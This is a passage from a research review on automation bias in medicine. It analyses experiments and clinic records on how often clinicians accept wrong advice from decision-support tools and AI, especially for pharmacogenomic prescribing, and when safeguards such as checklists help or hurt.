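In this example, the threshold is 0.12 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.857. The checklist improves accuracy if less than 85.7% of the advice is correct and reduces it if more is. With software that was right 98% of the time, the checklist would prevent about two errors per 1,000 decisions and cause about 20. A useful checklist may therefore become harmful when a hospital upgrades to a more accurate model.

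These results depend on the formula's assumptions. If clinicians were right in only 40% of the cases where the advice was wrong, but still 60% overall, the loss at 90% correct advice would grow from six decisions in 1,000 to nine. Under the original assumptions, both the clinician and the advice are wrong in 40 cases in 1,000, and a checklist that led clinicians to the right answer in six of them would cancel the original loss. A safeguard that helps clinicians find the facts can therefore do better than one that only makes them suspicious of the advice.

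### Weighing errors by harm

The calculation so far counts every error equally, but prescribing errors are rarely equally harmful. A full dose of capecitabine can poison a patient who has a faulty copy of DPYD, whereas leaving an intermediate metaboliser on clopidogrel may do no harm.

When 90% of the advice is correct, the checklist lowers accuracy because it causes 18 errors and prevents only 12. It still reduces total harm if the errors it prevents are on average more than 1.5 times as harmful as those it causes. If they are twice as harmful, for example, preventing 12 of them offsets 24 of the errors it causes. At 80% correct advice, the checklist improves accuracy but does net harm if the errors it causes are on average more than 1.5 times as harmful as those it prevents.

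The weights have to reflect what happens to the patient. A patient with a faulty DPYD copy who receives a full dose faces the same danger whether the doctor accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. A hospital should therefore have experts grade the possible errors in each test case before anyone sees the results.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also argue for measuring losses by their consequences. They define over-reliance as following the AI more often than a perfectly rational person with the same information would, so accepting advice that turns out to be wrong does not always count. They distinguish two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and one from following it in the wrong cases. This distinction helps in judging checklists, since a warning to "be careful" may only make clinicians follow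 the software less, while a prompt to compare the genotype with the laboratory report could help them tell which advice to follow.

Their framework also compares the clinician-software team with whichever of the two performs better alone. In the example, accepting every recommendation would give an accuracy of 90%, compared with 82.2% when clinicians use their judgement. On these figures, clinicians' review is worthwhile only if giving up a right answer for wrong advice is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. A hospital that measures only whether its checklist reduces commission errors would not detect that review lowers overall accuracy.

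### How simulations distort the estimates

Most experiments use vignettes, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. Participants may check less because no patient can come to harm, but they may also check more because they know they are in a study and because checking is easier with all the facts on one page. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the instructions told students to double-check alerts against a drug reference that was one click away. Checking is harder for a prescriber who has to find an outside laboratory's PDF. The researchers caution that their experiment cannot establish how common automation bias is in clinics.

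Medical students are easier to recruit than experienced prescribers, but they know less and may be easier to mislead. The students in the prescribing experiment missed nearly half of the dangerous orders even without alerts. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that experienced clinicians may also gain less from AI, though the results were inconsistent.

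Clinicians' unaided skill also affects whether a checklist improves accuracy. If the clinicians in the example were right 80% of the time unaided and the checklist changed r and s by the same amounts, it would prevent 16 wrong decisions in 1,000 and cause nine. The checklist would break even when 94.1% of the advice was correct, up from 85.7%. A checklist that failed among students could therefore still help specialist pharmacists.

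Researchers often plant many more errors in their experiments than a real system would make. In a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions from a purported AI, which built their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong instead of correct, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it can't be used to estimate how many mistakes a hospital should expect, because real systems err much less often.

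A high AI error rate in a study can make useful advice look harmful. Schemmer and colleagues tested their framework on 200 online workers who tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Among participants who saw the advice without explanations, r was 29.6%, s was 71.9%, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. If the AI had been right 86% of the time and r and s had stayed the same, the formula predicts that the advice would have raised their accuracy to about 65%.

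They might not have stayed the same, however. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites earlier research in which highly accurate automation increased automation bias, so resistance may be higher when half the advice is wrong than in a clinic where 2% is wrong. A hospital can put its own values of a and p into the formula, but it should measure r and s at more than one error rate. If 2% of the advice is wrong and clinicians are right 60% of the time unaided, though, only 12 of every 1,000 decisions could be used to estimate s.

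## How often clinicians follow wrong advice about treatment

In two simulated prescribing experiments, wrong advice led participants to abandon a correct decision in one-third to three-fifths of cases. In another experiment, on antibiotics, clinicians often ignored the wrong advice. A hospital needs to know why these results differ so much to predict how its own prescribers will behave. The experiments covered ordinary prescribing, decisions about whether to treat, and diagnosis, with advice from rule-based alerts, prewritten recommendations or AI, but none used a patient's genotype.

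### Medical students and false alerts

The 120 students in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* were in their final two years of medical school in Australia, and only seven reported any training in electronic prescribing. Each of the nine scenarios gave a short history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three.

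In the scenarios with incorrect alerts, the software missed that drug and flagged a safe one. Students who saw an alert could remove the drug, or keep it and enter an override reason.

| Software | Prescribed the dangerous drug (omission error) | Left out a safe drug (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students made these errors despite the instruction to double-check alerts.

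The group method from the previous section converts these figures into rates of reliance. Without software, students caught the dangerous drug in 50.9% of scenarios. When the software failed to flag it, they caught it in 22.2%, so their resistance to missing alerts was about 44%. They prescribed the safe drug in 92.6% of scenarios without software but in only 35.7% after a false alert, so their resistance to false alerts was about 39%. With correct alerts, they caught the dangerous drug in 91.7% of scenarios, so their adoption of correct advice was about 83%.

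Missing alerts and false alerts therefore have different consequences for a hospital. If students reacted the same way at every error rate, they would miss fewer dangerous drugs with software than without it, as long as the software flagged more than about 41% of them. But students without software rarely left out a safe drug, so false alerts could cause many mistakes and prevent almost none.

The figure for missing alerts may be too high, because every incorrect scenario contained both a missing alert and a false one. A student who had just removed a falsely flagged drug might have assumed that the problem was solved and stopped looking. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of a missing alert alone.

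Many students who overrode a false alert had looked the drug up, and one gave as the reason, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information." Others wrote that the patient regularly took the drug, or named the condition it was treating. Students gave the same kinds of reasons when they overrode correct alerts, so such reasons are poor evidence that the prescriber checked anything. Students who followed a false alert did not have to give a reason.

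### General practitioners and prewritten advice

Qualified doctors also changed right answers to wrong ones, though less often. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, gave 26 British general practitioners (GPs) 20 short cases each online. For each case, the GPs wrote a prescription, saw advice from a simulated decision support tool and then wrote a final prescription. The advice was wrong in six of each GP's 20 cases. In one case, a young man had a fever and an infected swelling on his elbow. The right answer was the antibiotic flucloxacillin with a painkiller, and the wrong options were painkillers alone.

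The GPs changed a right prescription to a wrong one in 27 of the 156 cases where the advice was wrong, so Goddard reports that they followed 17.3% of the wrong advice. But in many of those 156 cases, the GP's prescription was already wrong before the advice. The GPs were right before advice in 50.4% of all cases. If the same was true where the advice was wrong, they started with about 79 right prescriptions and changed 34% of them to wrong ones.

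The GPs also changed a wrong prescription to a right one 68 times. By the same reasoning, they received correct advice on about 181 prescriptions they had first got wrong, and they adopted it in 38% of those cases. That is close to the 34% rate for wrong advice, so the GPs seem to have been almost as willing to switch to wrong advice as to right advice. Their accuracy still rose to 58.3%, mainly because the tool was right 70% of the time. The students, by comparison, adopted correct alerts more readily than incorrect ones.

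Wrong advice could persuade even someone who knew what the experiment was about. A person who tested an early version of the experiment wrongly changed an antidepressant prescription from fluoxetine to duloxetine and reported "a very real sense of falling for the automation bias".

Goddard's estimates are imprecise, and the volunteers may have been unusual. A mailing to 3,005 GPs brought only 23 to the study's website, and Goddard recruited the other participants through personal contacts. The GPs answered in free text, so someone had to decide which prescriptions were right. Three outside clinicians who marked a sample of 20 agreed in 85% of their judgements.

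### AI that predicts who will respond to a drug

The experiments closest to pharmacogenomics concern an AI that sorts patients by how well a drug should work for them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited physicians through an online survey platform and analysed the answers of 223 in two experiments. The disease and the drug were invented. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. The AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

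The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whichever label they had. The 105 physicians still treated 89.3% of the patients with the "high" label and only 55.7% of those with the "low" label. For every 30 patients with the "low" label, about ten fewer were treated and about five fewer recovered than among 30 patients with the "high" label.

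The physicians could have discovered the mistake by comparing recoveries, but at the end they rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at an average of 69.5 for "high" patients and 51.0 for "low" patients. The correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still treated 78.3% of "high" patients and 36.8% of "low" patients, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

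Following the labels made the mistake harder to discover. A physician who treated 27 of the 30 "high" patients saw only three who went without the drug, which is too few to show how such patients do untreated. Pharmacogenomic alerts could create the same problem. If a hospital's doctors gave every patient labelled a poor metaboliser an alternative to clopidogrel, they would never see how such patients do on clopidogrel.

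Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and weren't told whether the system had been validated. This defence is stronger for the first few treatment decisions than for the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. No group saw patients without labels or with labels from a human expert, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect was due to the AI. Real prescribers, however, seldom see a clear outcome minutes after each decision, so they may find it even harder to learn that a label is wrong.

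### AI that recommends for or against treatment

Physicians may respond differently to advice for and against treatment. Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, gave 420 primary care physicians in the United States a short description of a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The physicians first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or, in the ADHD version, for a referral. They then saw a randomly chosen recommendation from a hypothetical AI tool and made a final decision. The table shows how many changed their minds. "Treatment" includes the referral.

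| First judgement | AI recommended treatment | AI recommended no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Against treatment | 66.7% changed | 18.2% changed |
| For treatment | 4.5% changed | 21.6% changed |

Some physicians changed their minds even when the AI agreed with them, so its influence is roughly the difference between the rates of change when it disagreed and when it agreed. A recommendation to treat raised the rate by about 48 percentage points among physicians who were initially against treatment, while a recommendation against treatment raised it by only 17 points among those initially in favour. The first figure is uncertain because few physicians initially opposed treatment, and the 95% confidence interval for the corresponding odds ratio runs from 2.8 to 28.9.

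Ryan and colleagues' results show how strongly advice influenced physicians but not how often it misled them. The study did not define a correct answer, so a physician who switched may have made a better decision.

The physicians also seem to have underestimated the AI's influence. Among those who first opposed treatment and then saw the AI recommend it, 66.7% changed their decision, but only 26.7% said they would have decided differently without the AI. A hospital that asks its prescribers whether alerts sway them could therefore be falsely reassured.

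### Antibiotic advice that clinicians often ignored

A British experiment had more favourable results. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), published in The Lancet Digital Health, recruited 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals. Each clinician read 12 cases of patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether each patient could switch to oral antibiotics. The clinicians had the usual information for every case, and for some cases they also had recommendations from an AI system, with optional explanations.

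Many decisions were the same with and without the AI, and clinicians could recognise and ignore its incorrect advice. Where the AI made a statistically significant difference, clinicians became more cautious. With the AI, the odds of switching to oral treatment were 0.13 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). The change was clearest in a case where both the AI and a separate guideline-based tool advised against switching. Only a minority of clinicians with the tools chose to switch, compared with most of those without them.

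The experiment was too small to rule out harm from wrong advice in any one case. With 42 clinicians in two groups, only about 21 would have seen each version of a case. If 17 of 21 decided correctly without the AI and 12 of 21 with it, the 24-percentage-point difference would not be statistically significant. The result is still hard to reconcile with the students' behaviour, since a false alert cut the share who prescribed the safe drug by 57 percentage points.

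### Wrong advice about diagnosis

Evidence from diagnosis suggests that neither experience in general practice nor training in AI is enough to stop doctors from following wrong advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, 50 GPs assessed skin lesions before and after seeing information that supposedly came from an AI. When the information was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and the share of correct management plans by 29 points, so wrong advice about a diagnosis can also lead to the wrong treatment. The GPs' confidence rose by 5.7 points in the same cases.

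*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the full report of the 2025 trial in Pakistan mentioned in the previous section. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose the six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources.

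Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores are averages across all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the adjusted difference in those cases was about 28 points.

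Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises medical research. The loss among those who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger than the group average. That loss also includes the help that sound advice would have given them. The trial included only physicians who had taken the course, and those who had not might have done even worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an added warning signal with 72 AI-trained physicians.

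### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can only suggest explanations. The table shows two of these differences: whether participants answered before seeing the advice, and what they could check the advice against.

| Study | Own answer first? | Available for checking | Response to wrong or opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* | No | Drug reference, one click away | Gave up about 56% of right decisions after a missing alert and 61% after a false one |
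| Goddard | Yes | Case description | Gave up about 34% of right prescriptions |
| Vinas and colleagues | No | Outcomes of earlier patients | Treated "low" patients 34 points less often than "high" patients |
| Ryan and colleagues | Yes | Case description | 66.7% switched to treatment and 21.6% switched away from it |
| Antibiotic study | No | Patient data and a national decision aid | Often ignored wrong advice |
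| *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* | Yes | The case itself | Correct management plans fell by 29 points |
| Trial of AI-trained physicians | No | Usual diagnostic references | Reasoning scores were 14 points lower |

Clinicians may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort, but this explanation doesn't fit every study. It fits the antibiotic study, since the clinicians had the patient's data and a decision aid in front of them. It also fits the experiments with invented patients, in which physicians had to keep track of recoveries among treated and untreated patients in two groups. But most of the students followed a false alert even though they could have found that it was wrong with one click and a little reading.

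The student experiment also tested difficulty directly by comparing scenarios with six pieces of information to scenarios with 17. The longer scenarios did not significantly change how often incorrect alerts misled students. This is weak evidence against difficulty as an explanation, because students could expose a false alert in either kind of scenario by looking up one drug. Without software, they missed the dangerous drug about as often in short scenarios (45.8%) as in long ones (48.3%), so the longer scenarios may not have been much harder. Goddard's GPs were less accurate and less confident in the cases that experts had rated as hard, but they did not abandon significantly more correct answers in those cases. They abandoned a correct answer only 27 times in total, so her experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

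Making information available does not ensure that clinicians use it. In the antibiotic study, they opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time. Ryan and colleagues gave some physicians a longer description of the AI tool than others, but the longer description made no difference to their decisions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites human-factors studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". A clinician who receives a genomic alert could likewise open the laboratory report and fail to notice that the reported genotype conflicts with the recommendation.

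Experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better than inexperienced ones, but experience does not fully protect them. In the mammography experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 24.8% of those mammograms correctly, only five percentage points more than the inexperienced group. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered qualified radiographers' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, less than half the loss among students. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) also found that clinicians who had finished their training and those who had not differed in how they responded to right and wrong AI advice.

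The evidence from prescribing is less clear. In Goddard's study, the more experienced GPs changed their answers less often, but they were no more accurate before or after the advice. They also gave up fewer right answers, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Experienced doctors may change fewer answers because they ignore good and bad advice alike.

General experience may also help little in an unfamiliar area. The physicians in the experiments with invented patients had worked for more than ten years on average, but the disease was fictitious, so none of them had any knowledge of it. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users with no medical role. A cardiologist who has prescribed clopidogrel for 20 years may know a lot about stents but very little about how a laboratory translates CYP2C19 genotypes into phenotypes.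 That experience would help the cardiologist notice that prasugrel is unsafe after a stroke, but would be less help in noticing a wrong phenotype.

The GPs in Goddard's study recorded a prescription before seeing any advice, and they gave up fewer right answers than the students, who did not answer first. The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology system described in the previous section, also answered first, and they gave up 35% of their right answers. These results are consistent with the idea that people are less likely to abandon an answer they have recorded. But the GPs and physicians were qualified and the students were not, so expertise could explain the difference equally well.

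Other results show that answering before seeing the advice does not reliably protect clinicians from following it when it is wrong. The GPs who assessed skin lesions had given their own answers first and still did much worse after receiving wrong information. Two-thirds of the physicians who had judged a patient unsuitable for treatment changed their minds when the AI disagreed. Clinicians in the antibiotic study often ignored wrong advice even though they had not recorded an answer first. Only an experiment that randomizes when the advice appears can isolate the effect of answering first.

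None of these experiments put patients at risk, and none varied the severity of the potential harm while keeping everything else the same. The danger in the students' scenarios ranged from significant to potentially lethal, but the published results do not compare errors by severity. We therefore don't know whether prescribers would check advice about a fluoropyrimidine, where a mistake can kill, more carefully than advice about a painkiller.

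Fear of blame could explain why advice in one direction had more influence than advice in the other. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may feel more exposed to legal liability if they reject an explicit recommendation to treat. In the antibiotic study, however, advice to leave the treatment unchanged had the strongest effect. Both results make sense if clinicians mainly follow advice that seems risky to ignore. A doctor might have to defend either untreated depression or an infection that returns after an early switch to tablets. The students' willingness to drop a flagged drug also fits this explanation, but neither study measured fear of blame.

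If the account is right, more prescribers would follow a wrong warning against a drug than a wrong message that the drug is safe. But missing alerts misled the students almost as often as false ones, which is a reason for caution about this prediction.

The researchers told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate" before warning them about occasional mistakes, which may have encouraged them to comply. The experiment had no group that heard a less flattering description, so it can't show how much this mattered. Vinas and colleagues expected the labels to have more influence on physicians who considered the AI reliable, but found no such relationship.

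Goddard found that GPs who trusted her simulated tool changed more answers than those who distrusted it, but trust in decision support in general made no difference. She asked about trust in the tool only at the end, so some GPs may have reported trusting it because they had already followed it. Even among the four GPs who called the tool's advice unreliable, two gave up at least one right answer after seeing it.

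## What has been observed when clinicians receive genetic advice

Nobody appears to have tested whether clinicians catch wrong pharmacogenomic advice from an AI. I found no such experiment in one search of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for work since 2024 or in two general web searches. I also found no trial of an acknowledgment step for this kind of advice, but I did not search for one specifically. I did not search the registry ClinicalTrials.gov directly, so it may list a relevant trial whose results are not yet published.

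Two registered trials concern wrong advice from language models, but the advice is about diagnosis. *Trust or Verify* set out in 2025 to measure automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT-4o, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the trial of warning signals mentioned in the previous section. Research on pharmacogenomic software has mostly addressed other questions. *Comparing LLM Output to Physician Notes for Pharmacogenomics*, from Stanford, graded the model's notes, not doctors' responses to them. *Optimizing pharmacogenomic clinical decision support*, from UF Health, studied how easily prescribers could use a page of genetic results.

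The closest evidence comes from experiments on recognising genetic syndromes, preparing tumour samples for genetic tests and choosing cancer treatment, and from records of how prescribers respond to rule-based genomic alerts.

### Geneticists and an AI that reads faces

Some genetic syndromes produce recognisable facial features, and AI tools can suggest a diagnosis from a photograph. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, tested one such tool with 31 medical geneticists, most of whom had more than ten years of clinical experience. The test used 18 photographs: three for each of five syndromes and three of people without a syndrome. For each photograph, the geneticists chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction and chose again. Eighteen geneticists saw only the predicted probabilities. The other 13 also saw explanations,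 which marked the parts of the face that had most influenced the prediction.

The researchers picked three photographs for each syndrome so that the AI was wrong about one of them. They scored a change from wrong to right as +1, a change from right to wrong as −1, and anything else as zero. The table converts the average scores into net changes per 100 photographs. The geneticists rated their confidence on a scale from −2 to +2.

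| Outcome after seeing the AI's prediction | Prediction only | Prediction with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, when the AI was right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Correct answers, when the AI was wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| Confidence, when the AI was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, when the AI was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

A wrong prediction therefore lowered the geneticists' accuracy slightly more than a right one raised it. Their accuracy still rose a little overall, by 5.6 correct answers per 100 photographs when they saw predictions without explanations, because the AI was right more often than wrong. If they reacted the same way at every error rate, such predictions would raise accuracy overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

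A net loss of 21.3 means that the geneticists gave up at least 21.3 right answers for every 100 photographs the AI got wrong. If 70 of their first answers to those 100 photographs were right, they abandoned at least 30% of them, which would be close to the rates among Goddard's GPs and the physicians who used CORA. The exact rate can't be calculated, because the scores combine changes in both directions and the published results don't include the number of first answers that were right.

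The explanations made the geneticists less confident when the AI was wrong, but these geneticists lost almost as many correct answers as those who saw no explanations. For one photograph of a child with Kabuki syndrome, the AI gave a probability of 89.5% to a different condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. Both groups did worse after seeing this prediction, and the group with explanations did worse than the other. With only 13 geneticists in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from explanations. But it gives hospitals no reason to assume that a doubtful clinician will change the decision.

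The experiment is useful mainly because the participants were specialists working in their own field. The task was artificial, though, because they had to choose a diagnosis from a photograph even when they would normally have asked for more information about the patient. No group looked at the photographs twice without the AI, so some of the changes may have come from taking a second look rather than from the AI.

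### Estimating tumour cells before a genetic test

AI can also affect a genetic result before the laboratory runs the test. A tumour sample contains healthy cells, whose DNA dilutes the tumour's. If 15% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and each carries a mutation in one of its two copies of a gene, only 7.5% of the gene copies in the sample carry the mutation. A test that can't detect such a small share will report that the mutation is absent, and the patient may not receive a drug that targets it.

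Pathologists therefore estimate the percentage of tumour cells first, and each type of test needs a different minimum. Overestimates are generally more harmful than underestimates because they can lead the laboratory to trust a negative result from an unsuitable sample.

The 28 pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment made this estimate. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. The experts changed a right answer to a wrong one to follow a wrong AI estimate in 38 of 560 assessments, the 7% described earlier, and changed a wrong answer to a right one to follow a correct AI estimate in only 29.

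Yet the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results are possible because a better estimate doesn't always lead to a better decision. If the true figure is 45%, moving an estimate from 60% to 50% reduces the error but leaves the sample on the same side of the threshold. If the true figure is 20%, moving an estimate from 22% to 27% adds only five points of error but makes an unsuitable sample look acceptable. The difference between 38 and 29 could be due to chance, but it shows why a hospital should score final decisions as well as the accuracy of the estimates.

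The experts made half of their assessments under a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. Their average weight of advice, in a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. However, a countdown only roughly imitates a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

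### When a model contradicts a clinical trial

In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024), 32 physicians chose between two treatments, called "red" and "blue", for invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians first saw results from a simulated clinical trial, in which patients on red survived longer without their disease getting worse. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction for the individual patient and chose again. Finally, they read how the researchers had supposedly trained and tested the model, and chose a third time.

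The 12 cases varied in four ways, including cytogenetic risk, which is the outlook suggested by chromosome changes in the cancer cells. For high-risk patients, the model predicted that the red treatment would not improve survival. Two of the cases differed only in cytogenetic risk. In the normal-risk case, the model's prediction matched the trial's result, and all 32 physicians chose the red treatment before and after seeing the prediction. In the high-risk case, 66% switched to the blue treatment.

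The table shows all six high-risk cases. A patient "fits" the trial if the trial's rules would have admitted them, and "fits" the model if the model's training data included similar patients.

| Fits the trial? | Fits the model? | Side effects predicted by the model | Switched after seeing the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Similar to the trial | 66% |
| Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 88% |
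| No | Yes | Similar to the trial | 56% |
| No | Yes | Worse with red | 72% |
| No | No | Similar to the trial | 72% |
| No | No | Worse with blue | 31% |

The physicians made these switches before they knew anything about the model's quality. In the fifth case, 23 of the 32 switched to the treatment the model favoured. When they learned that the training data had included no similar patients, their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again. The same information had more effect in the sixth case, where nine changed their choice. There the model had predicted no survival benefit from red but more side effects from blue, and these conflicting predictions may have made it easier for the physicians to reconsider.

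Warnings about a model can also reassure people. One of the six physicians interviewed afterwards said of this disclosure, "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it." In three of the cases, the physicians also learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's findings in a separate group of patients. Twenty of the 32 could not correctly describe this check, although they had just seen its results.

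Hussain and colleagues interpret the switching as a sign of automation bias. This is hard to establish because the cases had no correct answer. A doctor could reasonably give more weight to a prediction based on a patient's own chromosomes than to a trial average, especially if the trial would have excluded that patient. The screen also labelled the trial data "Population Level" and the model's output "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant. The fifth case is the most troubling because the physicians had little reason to trust the model for that patient, though they had little reason to trust the trial either.

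Most of the physicians were still in training and all were under 41, so senior haematologists might respond differently. The physicians also had to choose one treatment at each step and could not postpone the decision or ask a colleague.

### What genomic alerts change in everyday prescribing

Clinic records show that genomic advice can strongly influence prescribing. *Pharmacogenomics-Based Point-of-Care Clinical Decision Support Significantly Alters Drug Prescribing* (2017) analysed 2,279 outpatient encounters in eight kinds of specialty clinic. The patients had already had genetic tests, and doctors could consult a tool that marked drugs green, yellow or red according to the patient's genes. The odds that a doctor would change a red drug were 26.2 times the odds for a drug without genetic information (confidence interval 9.0 to 75.3). For yellow drugs, the odds were 2.4 times as high (1.7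 to 3.5).

If doctors changed 5% of the drugs without genetic information, for example, these odds ratios would mean that they changed about 58% of red drugs and 11% of yellow ones. The effect would still be large, but an odds ratio of 26.2 would then mean that doctors changed red drugs about 12 times as often, not 26 times. When doctors consulted the tool, they prescribed no red drugs during the study.

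This result shows that the advice influenced doctors, but it isn't evidence of automation bias, because the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice. If every red light was correct, a doctor who checked each one and a doctor who obeyed without thinking would have the same records. The doctors also chose when to consult the tool, so those who did may already have been more willing to change a prescription.

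Other studies of genomic alerts have the same limitation. *Clinician adherence to pharmacogenomics prescribing recommendations in clinical decision support alerts* (Nguyen, Crews and colleagues) examined how clinicians at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital responded to 4,783 recommendations.

Doctors also follow genomic advice from people. *Design and Early Implementation Successes and Challenges of a Pharmacogenetics Consult Clinic* describes a clinic where a pharmacist advised primary care physicians about patients who had side effects or little benefit from certain drugs. The physicians accepted 87% of the recommendations. They had referred these patients themselves, so they wanted the advice, whereas an alert usually interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug.

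### Alerts that clinicians override or never see

Prescribers often reject genomic alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* cites published acceptance rates ranging from 19.5% to 92% and reports that Sanford Health's clinicians accepted 62.6% of its alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers. These alerts warn that a patient with reduced CYP2C9 activity may clear the drug slowly, which raises the risk of side effects such as stomach bleeding.

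Acceptance at Sanford depended heavily on whether the patient had taken such a painkiller before. Clinicians accepted 96.1% of alerts for patients with no earlier prescription and 70.8% when the last one was more than 409 days old. When it was more recent, they accepted only 25.1%. (The researchers chose 409 days because it best separated accepted from overridden alerts in their own data, so other hospitals might find a different cut-off.)

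Many of these overrides may have been reasonable, but past use is incomplete evidence that a painkiller is safe for a patient, because the danger grows with long use and high doses. The 96.1% rate raises the opposite concern, that doctors might be least likely to reject a wrong alert when the patient is new to the drug. The study did not test this, but a doctor treating a new patient has no history of use to compare with the alert, and Sanford's alerts removed the painkiller by default, so accepting one took little effort.

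The Sanford data also show that accepting an alert can differ from prescribing accurately. The guideline generally recommends a lower dose for intermediate metabolisers and a different drug for poor metabolisers. But after alerts for intermediate metabolisers, clinicians removed the painkiller without ordering a replacement 1,026 times and changed the dose only 63 times. The researchers counted both responses as acceptance. Some patients may not have needed a painkiller, but others may have lost a treatment that the guideline would have allowed at a lower dose.

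At the cancer centre studied by Nguyen and colleagues, clinicians spent a median of seven seconds on an alert and at most 68. They accepted 31% of the 26 alerts, dismissed 42%, and overrode the rest, as described earlier. Dismissing an alert kept the drug on order and allowed the alert to appear again. Seven seconds may be enough for a doctor who knows the patient and has seen the same alert before, but it leaves hardly any time to find the laboratory report and compare the genotype.

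Genetic results can also go unused when no alert appears. *Clinician Experiences at the Frontier of Pharmacogenomics and Future Directions*, a review, reports that clinicians generally found the results easy to understand but had trouble remembering to look for them. One patient was prescribed the antidepressant duloxetine even though an earlier test had flagged a severe interaction with the patient's genes. The prescriber's notes did not mention the test. In *Utilizing a Human–Computer Interaction Approach to Evaluate the Design*, a usability study, some participants did not know where the record stored genetic results.

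The duloxetine case would be an omission error only if the prescriber had relied on software to give a warning. Doctors who depend on alerts need to know which results the software cannot read. An alert could remind a doctor who had simply forgotten about the test. One participant in the usability study wanted an alert every time anyone ordered the drug, but another worried that repeating it for each dose change would cause fatigue.

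### What prescribers think of AI-generated alerts

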